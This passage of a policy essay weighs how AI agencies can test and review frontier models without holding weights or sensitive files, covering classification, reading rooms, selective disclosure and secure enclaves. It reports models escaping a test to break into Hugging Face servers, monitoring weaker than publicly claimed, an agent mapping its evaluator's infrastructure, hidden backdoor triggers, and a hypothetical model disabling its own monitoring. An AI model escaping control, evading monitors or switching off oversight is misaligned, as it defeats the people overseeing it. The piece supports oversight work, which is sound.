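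In a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. They were arguing about export controls, not Warner's account. But if Mythos found the flaws in classified networks and is not unique, other models could probably find them too, including some that America's rivals can download.

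The test may still have made the networks safer if the agencies fixed what Mythos found. But it is a reason not to assume that a classified network would keep model weights out of a capable state's reach.

### Who is shut out?

Classification protects information partly by limiting who can see it, which also shuts out people who could use it well. Getting a Top Secret clearance often takes many months, and clearances are generally open only to US citizens. An agency that needs a specialist for a 30-day test may have to choose from people who are already cleared.

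Classification may also keep information from the developer's own staff. Suppose NSA testers find a way past a model's cyber safeguards and classify the method. Only engineers with clearances could hear the details, and they could not take the details back to their desks or put them into the model's ordinary training data. The flaw might then remain because the people best placed to fix it did not know about it.

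Classification would also make casual cooperation with allied testers harder, because every exchange would need authority and a secure way to send the material. Sharing would still be possible. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies share classified information with foreign governments, for example with the consent of the agency it came from, and the United States routinely shares intelligence with Britain. Conner points out that it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from giving their models to foreign governments. When Axios asked whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

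Classification also keeps useful information from outside researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a technical report, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argues that people now working on this danger cannot know whether the government's review tests for it, or whether their own safeguards conflict with the secret requirements.

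The public has to take the tests on trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, compares the framework to bank regulation, in which outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. Protect Democracy says that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects that Trump has taken control of the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. These complaints are stronger if VandeHei is right that the administration has blocked models under an officially voluntary framework.

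Secrecy may even reduce the number of models the government sees. People in the industry told Semafor that companies not at the August briefing may decline to take part because they know too little about the terms.

### The case for keeping it secret

The administration has explained itself mostly through unnamed sources and legal filings. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) gives two defences, national security and the likelihood that the framework will change as the technology does. The second is weak because governments often amend published rules.

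National security justifies secrecy better for some parts of the scheme than for others. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train a model on them and the scores would mean nothing. If the precise threshold were public, a company might be tempted to keep a model just below it. A Semafor columnist writes that the scheme's real purpose may be to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. There is also a case for protecting the names of trusted partners. The people who got into Mythos without permission were helped by a contractor's access, and a public list of partners would show the next group which organisations to try.

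The reasons for classifying the tests don't obviously apply to the program's general rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but told The Daily Signal that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review.

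Developers outside the August briefing need to read the rules on confidentiality and insider risk more than any other part, so that they can judge whether the government is fit to hold a model. A thief would learn little from a rule that officials must delete their records within 30 days of a release, or that no more than ten people may have an account, but could learn more from the settings of the network's defences. Executive Order 13526 already provides a way to separate the two. When only a small part of a document is classified, officials should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable.

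## Can officials read documents without keeping copies?

A secure reading room is a physical or online place where officials can read documents but not keep copies. Giancarlo wanted the CFTC to inspect source code this way, on the owner's premises, and American bank regulators promised in July 2026 to consider it for a bank's most sensitive files. The main advantage of a reading room is that the documents are never stored on the agency's servers, where hackers could steal them.

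How well a reading room works depends on its rules. Someone has to host it, check who the readers are, log what they open and decide whether they may take their notes with them. The agency also needs a way to turn what its staff read into an official record, because otherwise it may be unable to act on the information.

### How the nuclear regulator audits power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, uses online reading rooms routinely. A plant's owner needs the NRC's approval to change its licence, for example to run the reactor at higher power. NRC engineers often want to check the calculations behind the application, which may be long and may contain the reactor designer's trade secrets. They can do this in an audit, which usually goes like this:

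1. The NRC sends the company a plan that names the audit team, the subject, the dates and the documents it wants to see.
2. The company puts the documents on a password-protected portal that it runs. Each NRC employee or contractor gets a separate password and must accept the conditions of use when logging in.
3. The team reads the documents and questions the company's engineers. The portal has to prevent the team from printing, saving or downloading anything.
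4. The NRC writes a summary of what the team examined, which it normally publishes.
5. If the NRC wants to rely on a particular fact in its decision, it makes the company submit that fact formally, and the submission becomes part of the official record.

The fifth step would suit AI well. NRC engineers can read hundreds of pages and put only the few that matter on the record. The company can ask the NRC to withhold any trade secrets in those pages from the public, but it must explain why in a sworn statement. The agency still holds some secrets, but far fewer than if it had collected everything its engineers wanted to read.

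The public loses some access under this system. The Freedom of Information Act covers records that an agency has created or obtained. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private organisation's data did not become agency records just because the government had a right to see them. A journalist can therefore get the NRC's audit summary but probably not the documents on the company's portal.

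The NRC can also refuse a licence change if the company won't put the evidence on the record. Most AI agencies lack this power, including CAISI, which doesn't issue licences.

### A guarded room for trade talks

Between 2013 and 2016 the EU and the United States negotiated a trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership. The American government did not want its negotiating positions to circulate freely among European governments and parliaments, so many politicians could read the combined draft only in special rooms. Germany's economics ministry opened one for members of parliament in early February 2016. Members gave up their phones and read the text on the ministry's computers for up to two hours while a guard watched. They could make handwritten notes but not copy out passages, and they could not tell voters what they had read.

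Members complained that this was too little time for long, technical documents in English. An agency would have the same problem if it sent a lawyer alone to read about a new training method.

On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the draft. It had retyped them to protect its source, and nobody has publicly established who the source was. The leak may not have come from a reading room, because negotiators and other officials had their own copies. A reading room only limits copying by the people who have to use it. If a developer let CAISI read a report on its premises but emailed the same report to officials in Sacramento and Brussels, a thief would try to steal the emailed copies.

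### Inspecting a vendor's source code

Britain used a more permanent arrangement for Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for British phone networks. From 2010, specialists examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury. They had British security clearances, but Huawei employed them and paid for the centre. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government kept the staff on Huawei's payroll, partly to give them full access to the company's code and engineers, but set up an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

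In 2019, despite Huawei's funding, the board reported serious and systematic defects in the company's software engineering and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

The centre's staff also had trouble confirming that the source code they were reading was the same code that ran in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning it into finished software was so complicated. Any reading room could have a similar problem. An AI official who reads a developer's safety procedures can't tell from the document whether anyone follows them. The document also can't describe weaknesses that the developer hasn't found. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Reading about the systems would probably not have revealed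 them.

Microsoft has let governments inspect the source code of Windows since 2003. It later opened centres in several countries where visiting specialists can study code on Microsoft's computers but cannot take copies away. In 2004 part of the code for two older versions of Windows appeared on the internet. Microsoft said its programme for governments was not responsible, and the evidence pointed to Mainsoft, a business partner that had its own copy. One leak proves little, but this one apparently came from a company that kept the code rather than a visitor who had read it.

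A reviewer who keeps no copies may still learn how to attack a product. In 2016 Hewlett Packard Enterprise let a firm working for a Russian defence agency review the code of ArcSight, security software that the Pentagon used. The company said the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the building. Former American intelligence officials told Reuters the reviewers could have found weaknesses anyway. Nobody appears to have shown that Russia exploited any, but the danger is clear for a document about the defences around model weights, because the weaknesses may fit on one page.

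### METR reads Anthropic's files

The AI proposals closest to a reading room usually don't use that term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries and share the sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties, through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries. If a developer can't usefully summarise how it divides its computing power, they suggest that it show the figures to third parties under nondisclosure agreements or include them in confidential reports to regulators. The two options carry different risks, because a confidential report leaves a copy in the agency's files.

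They cite METR's work with Anthropic as an arrangement worth expanding. It began with a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage something important. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts so METR could judge what public readers would miss.

The access had become much deeper by 15 October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's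 six members worked in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. This is effectively a reading room, although the readers are from a nonprofit, not a government.

METR published two assessments that autumn that show what such a room makes possible. The first relied on the older, narrower kind of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report on the dangers of its models. The section covers misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company checked the text.

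Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could warn the public about this weakness without publishing the examples, which might have helped someone evade the monitoring.

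### What Anthropic cut from the November assessment

In the second assessment, METR tried to measure how much Anthropic had sped up its progress by using its own models to help develop their successors. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the models for free.

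Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance. A rival would learn a great deal from these files about how Anthropic trains its models and what it plans to do next.

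METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers of the public version cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz especially regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, from which policymakers might have learned whether anything would soon slow Anthropic down.

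METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The remaining evidence supports the conclusion only loosely. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores puts Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but that other reasonable calculations give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who prefers "about twice" is partly trusting METR's account of files that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

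*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

There are still good reasons to take the result seriously, because METR published two criticisms that a reviewer who wanted only to please its host would have had little reason to publish. The first came from a companion review comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, while in the private version it put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa reports that METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied 1.97, and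 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The second is in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Restricting information weakens some reviews less than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

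Honest readers can also disagree about what they have read. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Two NRC engineers who check the same calculation against the same rules should usually agree, but METR's own team was not unanimous about how fast Anthropic was accelerating. Until the methods improve, an agency should probably send several readers with different views and publish their disagreements.

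### Parliament asks for the full report

In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that oversees business and technology asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was too commercially sensitive, but conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

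The committee's chair replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

Anthropic may have a reason to hesitate that the letters do not mention. In 2018 another Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and then published many of them. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs who do this. A company that gives a committee a copy therefore relies largely on the committee's promise not to publish it.

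Byrne asked for a copy and White refused, but neither suggested a reading room. MPs could read the full assessment at Anthropic's London office, with a specialist adviser, and publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions. Anthropic would still have to trust the MPs not to repeat the details, but it wouldn't have to rely on the security of Parliament's email system. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

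### What readers can take with them

In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and in May they probed its network and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An intruder at METR will find less to steal if a developer's most sensitive files stay on its own machines.

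A spy could still bribe an official who reads the documents, or recruit someone before they join the agency. That person could photograph the screen or remember the important parts. They would struggle to memorise six months of training measurements, but could easily remember that a developer had switched from one method to another.

Suppose the company has a 10% chance of a leak each year, and each reader independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is about 11.8% with ten readers and 10.5% with three. If an agency with a 5% risk instead keeps its own copy all year, the chance is 14.5%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the number of readers matters so much when there is no agency copy to steal. A reader's leak will also usually contain less than a stolen file.

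Notes are harder to manage. If officials can't take any, they will make mistakes, and they may be unable to explain their findings to a colleague. If they take detailed notes back to the office, the agency builds up the information it was trying not to hold. The company could check the notes before officials take them away, but it would then see what worries the officials. It is probably better to keep the notes at the reading room, in a safe that only the agency can open, and let officials take away a short summary without technical details.

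### The host can watch the readers

A portal that records every page an official opens protects the company by helping to catch anyone who copies too much. But the company can also see from the records what the official is interested in. If three investigators spend a week reading about one failed safety test, the company can prepare its answers or a legal defense in advance.

The worst known dispute of this kind was between two parts of the US government, the CIA and the Senate Intelligence Committee. From 2009, committee staff investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners by reading millions of pages at a building the CIA had leased in Virginia. The CIA ran the network they used but had agreed to stay out of the committee's part. In March 2014 the committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, revealed that the CIA had removed more than 900 documents or pages after making them available,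 and had later searched the staff's files. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five of the agency's employees had improperly gained access to the committee's part of the network.

The committee's staff had also carried a printed copy of part of an important internal review out of the room and back to the Senate, because they feared the review would disappear. Feinstein defended this by pointing out that the CIA had destroyed interrogation videotapes before. Readers who distrust whoever holds the documents have a strong incentive to keep copies, which the room is meant to prevent.

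An AI developer also controls what goes into the room. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, although METR received more than it had expected, according to Brinsa. An agency can reduce both problems by having a neutral firm run the room and keep the logs sealed unless someone suspects a leak. It can also request many more documents than it needs, so that its requests reveal less about its suspicions, but the readers then see more secrets.

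### Can an agency enforce the law without copies?

Suppose an official reads that a model tried to disable its own monitoring, and the developer later denies it. If the official only remembers the document, the agency will struggle to persuade a judge. The developer might have deleted or changed the document by then.

Audit regulators have insisted on a way around this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, and for years China refused to let it inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. An agreement in August 2022 allowed the board to keep whatever information it needed, and its inspectors read complete, unredacted audit files in Hong Kong that autumn. The NRC gets a similar result by making companies submit the facts it relies on.

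A duty to preserve documents would help where an agency takes no copies. California and New York already require developers to keep unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but an investigator may also need emails and test logs. Under federal law, anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison. That should deter most executives, but prosecutors have to know that the record existed and prove intent.

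The agency can check whether a document has changed since an official read it without keeping a copy. When the official reads the file, software can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. The agency keeps the hash, and a thief could not reconstruct a long report from it. If the developer later produces a different version, the hashes won't match. However, the agency can't use the hash to recover a deleted file.

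Officials could avoid keeping copies if a neutral firm held a sealed one. Software companies often leave their source code with such a firm, which releases it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. A developer could similarly deposit whatever officials had read, and the firm would release it only on a court's order. This would add another custodian, which might hold every developer's secrets in one place. Encryption would greatly reduce the danger if the firm held the encrypted file and a court held the key, because a thief would need to break into both. California's legislature could add a deposit requirement to SB 53, while CAISI would have to persuade each developer to agree.

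## How little can an agency hold and still learn enough?

A reading room keeps documents off an agency's servers, but officials who visit it may still read far more than they need. An agency can also limit the damage from a leak by deciding what it wants to know and asking only for that. Under limited access, officials see selected facts, or they query or test a model, without holding the weights or the full records.

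An agency that asks for less information may miss the problem it is looking for, because it sees only what the developer has selected.

### Four kinds of facts about internal models

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for selecting facts. It covers models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, and sorts the useful facts into four categories.

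| Category | Examples | Danger of disclosing them | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; how an internal model relates to public ones; the share of internal computing it uses | Reveals research strategy, and may push rivals to speed up | Normalised figures; a short delay before publication; a confidential report for anything the developer can't summarise |
| Usage | Which tasks the model does; how long it works without human steering | Shows rivals how the developer works, and may embarrass it if humans check little | Public summaries; details for trusted third parties |
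| Safety mitigations | Which monitoring systems are in place; how the developer has tried to defeat them | Helps attackers, or a misbehaving model, to get past the safeguards | Redacted public accounts; secure document transfer for the rest |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access; how staff report problems | Mostly embarrassment, which may discourage a developer from examining itself closely | Public summaries; an agreement to keep outside reviews confidential |

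A normalised figure gives a proportion or a rate instead of an amount. For example, a developer could report that sensitive internal work takes 40% of the computing it uses to run models in-house, without revealing how many chips that is. If the share rose to 60% the next quarter, officials would know that the developer was relying more on its own models. A thief who stole both reports would also learn this, but wouldn't learn the size of the operation.

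Delaying publication or keeping reports confidential does little to prevent theft from an agency, because the agency would still hold the details while they were most sensitive. Summaries and normalised figures help more, because they make the files less valuable to a thief.

An agency can also ask for less when little has changed. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. They cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) to match the detail in each report to how much capability or risk has increased since the last one. If little had increased, a developer could mostly confirm its earlier assessment, and the agency would have one fewer detailed document to protect.

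Officials cannot easily check any of these reports. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its models' risks, but think it has little incentive to, because regulators can later use its published safety framework as evidence against it. That seems too optimistic, because a summary can mislead without containing anything false, as the public version of Anthropic's August report showed. The shorter the summary, the more the agency needs some other way to test it.

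### Who should receive which facts?

An earlier proposal restricted who would receive information more than what developers would report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that only governments should learn about a model's architecture, training data and upcoming training runs. Test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

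Developers could make similar distinctions within government, for example by sending evidence of a dangerous biological capability to biosecurity specialists and not to every agency in the scheme. This reduces the number of custodians and does little harm if the other agencies had no use for the evidence.

The rest of the scheme protects secrets from rivals better than from thieves. Its examples of information for governments include the known flaws in software a developer uses and the locations of the data centres where it trains models. Together these would resemble the manuals that the first OPM intruder stole. Descriptions of encryption, access controls and staff screening would also go to rival developers and outside experts, because Kolt and colleagues class them as safety information. They insist that recipients have good security, but sorting documents mainly by commercial value can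 mean that some of those most dangerous if stolen are shared most widely.

### A bill that would let the government ask for everything

In September 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed nearly the opposite in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to supply whatever the department needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

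The bill's only specific protection is its call for "classified testing and evaluation". It has no rules on where the department would keep the weights, who could use them, whether other agencies could have copies or when the department must delete them. General laws such as the Trade Secrets Act would still apply, but contractors run nearly all of the department's national laboratories, and most contractors seem to fall outside that act.

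The Energy Department has guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades, so it would probably be a better custodian than the Commerce Department. It would also become the one place where a spy could steal every leading American model.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. It does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

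Supporters have not clearly explained why the department would need the weights. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, praises the bill for making developers disclose "essentially all information about the system" before release. The author expects this to help the government understand what is coming, but does not argue separately for disclosing weights. The author's main complaint is about timing. He or she would also require disclosure before training begins and before a developer uses a model internally. The bill may already partly do this, since developers must supply material on request whether or not they plan a release.

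### What can a tester learn from inside a model?

A second paper by Charnock, with different co-authors, gives a better technical argument for deep access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access.

With black-box access, a tester asks questions and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This can reveal many dangerous abilities, but nobody can try every question. If someone has trained a model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase, a tester who never types that phrase will find nothing wrong.

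Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The tester may also train the model further on chosen examples to see whether an ability that seemed absent was only hidden. The probabilities can reveal trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a tester can use them to work out parts of a model's architecture.

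White-box access lets the tester examine and change the numbers inside the model as it works. This can expose dangerous behaviour that asking it questions would not reveal. It also makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model and, in principle, to recover its weights.

None of this requires the agency to own a copy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through a controlled connection while keeping the weights on its own servers, or let testers use them on its premises. The case for looking inside a model therefore supports the Hawley–Blumenthal bill less than it first appears to. Owning a copy would mainly make the agency more independent. It could run tests without the developer watching, be sure that nobody had altered the model between tests, and continue testing if the developer stopped cooperating.

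Deep access also isn't always worthwhile. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and would reserve white-box access mainly for large leaps in capability or cases where the release decision depends on the results. The time available also limits how much information an agency can use. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. An agency with only a week should not collect hundreds of pages that it won't have time to read.

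Documents and access to the model can't fully replace each other. Even someone with the complete training data would struggle to find a secret trigger phrase by black-box testing.

### Four places to run the test

The agency's risk depends heavily on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | What a thief could take from the agency | What the tester can find out | Who can see the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
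| Remote queries | Login details that work until the developer cancels them; saved answers | How the model responds and, if the developer allows it, something of its inner workings | The agency and the developer |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Testers' notes, and whatever they remember | Potentially almost everything, including engineers' explanations | The agency and usually the developer, whose machines run the test |
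| Secure enclave | The results and the agency's own questions | Whatever the approved test program measures | Only the agency, if the enclave works |
| Full copy of the weights | The model itself | Anything the agency has the skill and computers to test | Only the agency |

The last column matters because agencies have to keep their test questions secret too. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident if they ended up in its training data. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Government questions may also be dangerous in themselves, because a good test of nuclear knowledge can reveal what the examiner knows.

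Some of the distrust is about fairness. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of proprietary AI, argues that evaluators without enough privacy cannot easily convince others that they are independent or that their results are sound. A developer can promise not to record the test questions, but the agency has to trust that promise.

A model can also collect a tester's secrets during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to explore the system it was running on. UK AISI reports that the agent identified the institute by name, mapped part of its cloud infrastructure, reconstructed a timeline of its research and inferred the operator's full name. If the model behind such an agent runs on a developer's servers, everything the agent reads passes through those servers. In October 2026 UK AISI described recent security changes to its evaluations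 and the work still to be done.

Giving an evaluator a full copy of the model best protects the test questions but puts the weights at greatest risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading proprietary model just to keep its questions secret. Developers have evidently decided that protecting a test does not justify the risk to the weights.

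### CAISI and the models without safeguards

The US government's agreements with developers show how hard it is to keep access limited. CAISI's predecessor made the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and NIST presented them as only a start. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. A software trade group quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work.

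By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of model versions with reduced safeguards. Testers need these versions because if an ordinary one refuses to write a computer virus, for example, they cannot tell whether it could write one, and a criminal may later find a way past the refusal.

The same feature makes stolen access unusually dangerous. A thief with an account for the reduced-safeguard version can make many harmful requests that the ordinary version's filters would block. The account also stays valuable after the model's release because the public never gets that version, whereas a stolen account for the ordinary version gives early access to a product that anyone may soon be able to buy.

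Reduced safeguards matter less when a thief has the model's weights than when the thief has only access, because anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. A developer that keeps the weights and gives testers only access should therefore protect a tester's password to a reduced-safeguard version almost as carefully as the model itself.

If the developer turns off its logs to keep the agency's questions secret, it may also lose the means of noticing that an intruder is using the agency's account. As a compromise, it could record when each account is active and how many questions it sends, but not the questions themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each tester access only to what their job requires. The developer could also remove only the safeguards that matter for a particular test, so that a team testing cyberattacks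 doesn't get a model that will also discuss nerve agents.

Access has also spread beyond CAISI's own staff. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part, and an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, regularly gives feedback. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to be independent, secure, technically competent and able to act. The new reporting line may weaken the centre's independence and add readers the developers did not expect.

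The least transparent part of the agreements is the classified testing they allow. The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as leading unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may run the classified ones. If those tests need a copy of the weights, perhaps of a version with reduced safeguards, the government's access will no longer be limited.

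### Can a sealed computer keep both sides' secrets?

A secure enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data and code from the machine's operator. It could let an agency test a model without seeing the weights, and without the developer seeing the questions. A test works roughly like this:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually on a cloud provider's computers. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
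2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software inside. Both sides check it to confirm that the enclave is running the program they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, each over an encrypted connection. Both must approve the code before it runs.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The third step is the hard one because a developer's code for running a model may itself be a trade secret, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software for these tests, lets each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

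OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had published years earlier, in place of a secret model, and five rows of public biology data in place of a secret test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The tester could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would not accept for a secret model.

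The first trial with real secrets was announced on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that previously either evaluators had to expose their questions or developers had to expose their weights. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on its own cloud, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

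The tests ran as planned. Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google didn't see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report gives no scores, so the trial is evidence that the method works on a small commercial model, but not that the model is safe.

Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, openly acknowledge the gaps. AVERI could not check all of Google's code because rewriting it to allow this would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild part of the operating software to confirm that it matched the published version. Google's own services also signed and verified the report of what the enclave was running.

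That last gap matters most for a government. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but in this trial the cloud provider was also the developer from which AVERI was hiding its questions. In October 2025 researchers also demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which is difficult for a foreign hacker to get but easy for whoever runs the data centre. An agency with very sensitive questions should therefore prefer an enclave in a third company's building, as in the 2024 trial, which used Microsoft's cloud.

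Size is a further obstacle, because the largest models run across many chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model. Enclaves also suit fixed lists of questions better than open-ended exploration. A tester who wants to follow up a strange answer with a new program needs both sides to approve it, which could take another half an hour, or much longer if lawyers are involved.

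NIST is working with OpenMined on research into tests that protect both sides' secrets, so CAISI may be able to try enclaves fairly soon, at least on smaller models.

### An incident, a hacking test and a claim about training

Suppose an unreleased model switches off part of its own monitoring for six hours, and the developer has to report it. Officials need to know what happened, whether it harmed anyone, what made it possible and when the developer will fix it. The developer can cover all of that in one page, sent through an encrypted portal. The exact inputs that caused the failure can stay with the developer until the repair, and a specialist can read them there. The agency should keep the page, because several similar incidents may form a pattern, but a thief would gain little from it beyond an embarrassing story. A company that has signed the EU's Code could not follow this plan completely,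 because its later reports must include the inputs.

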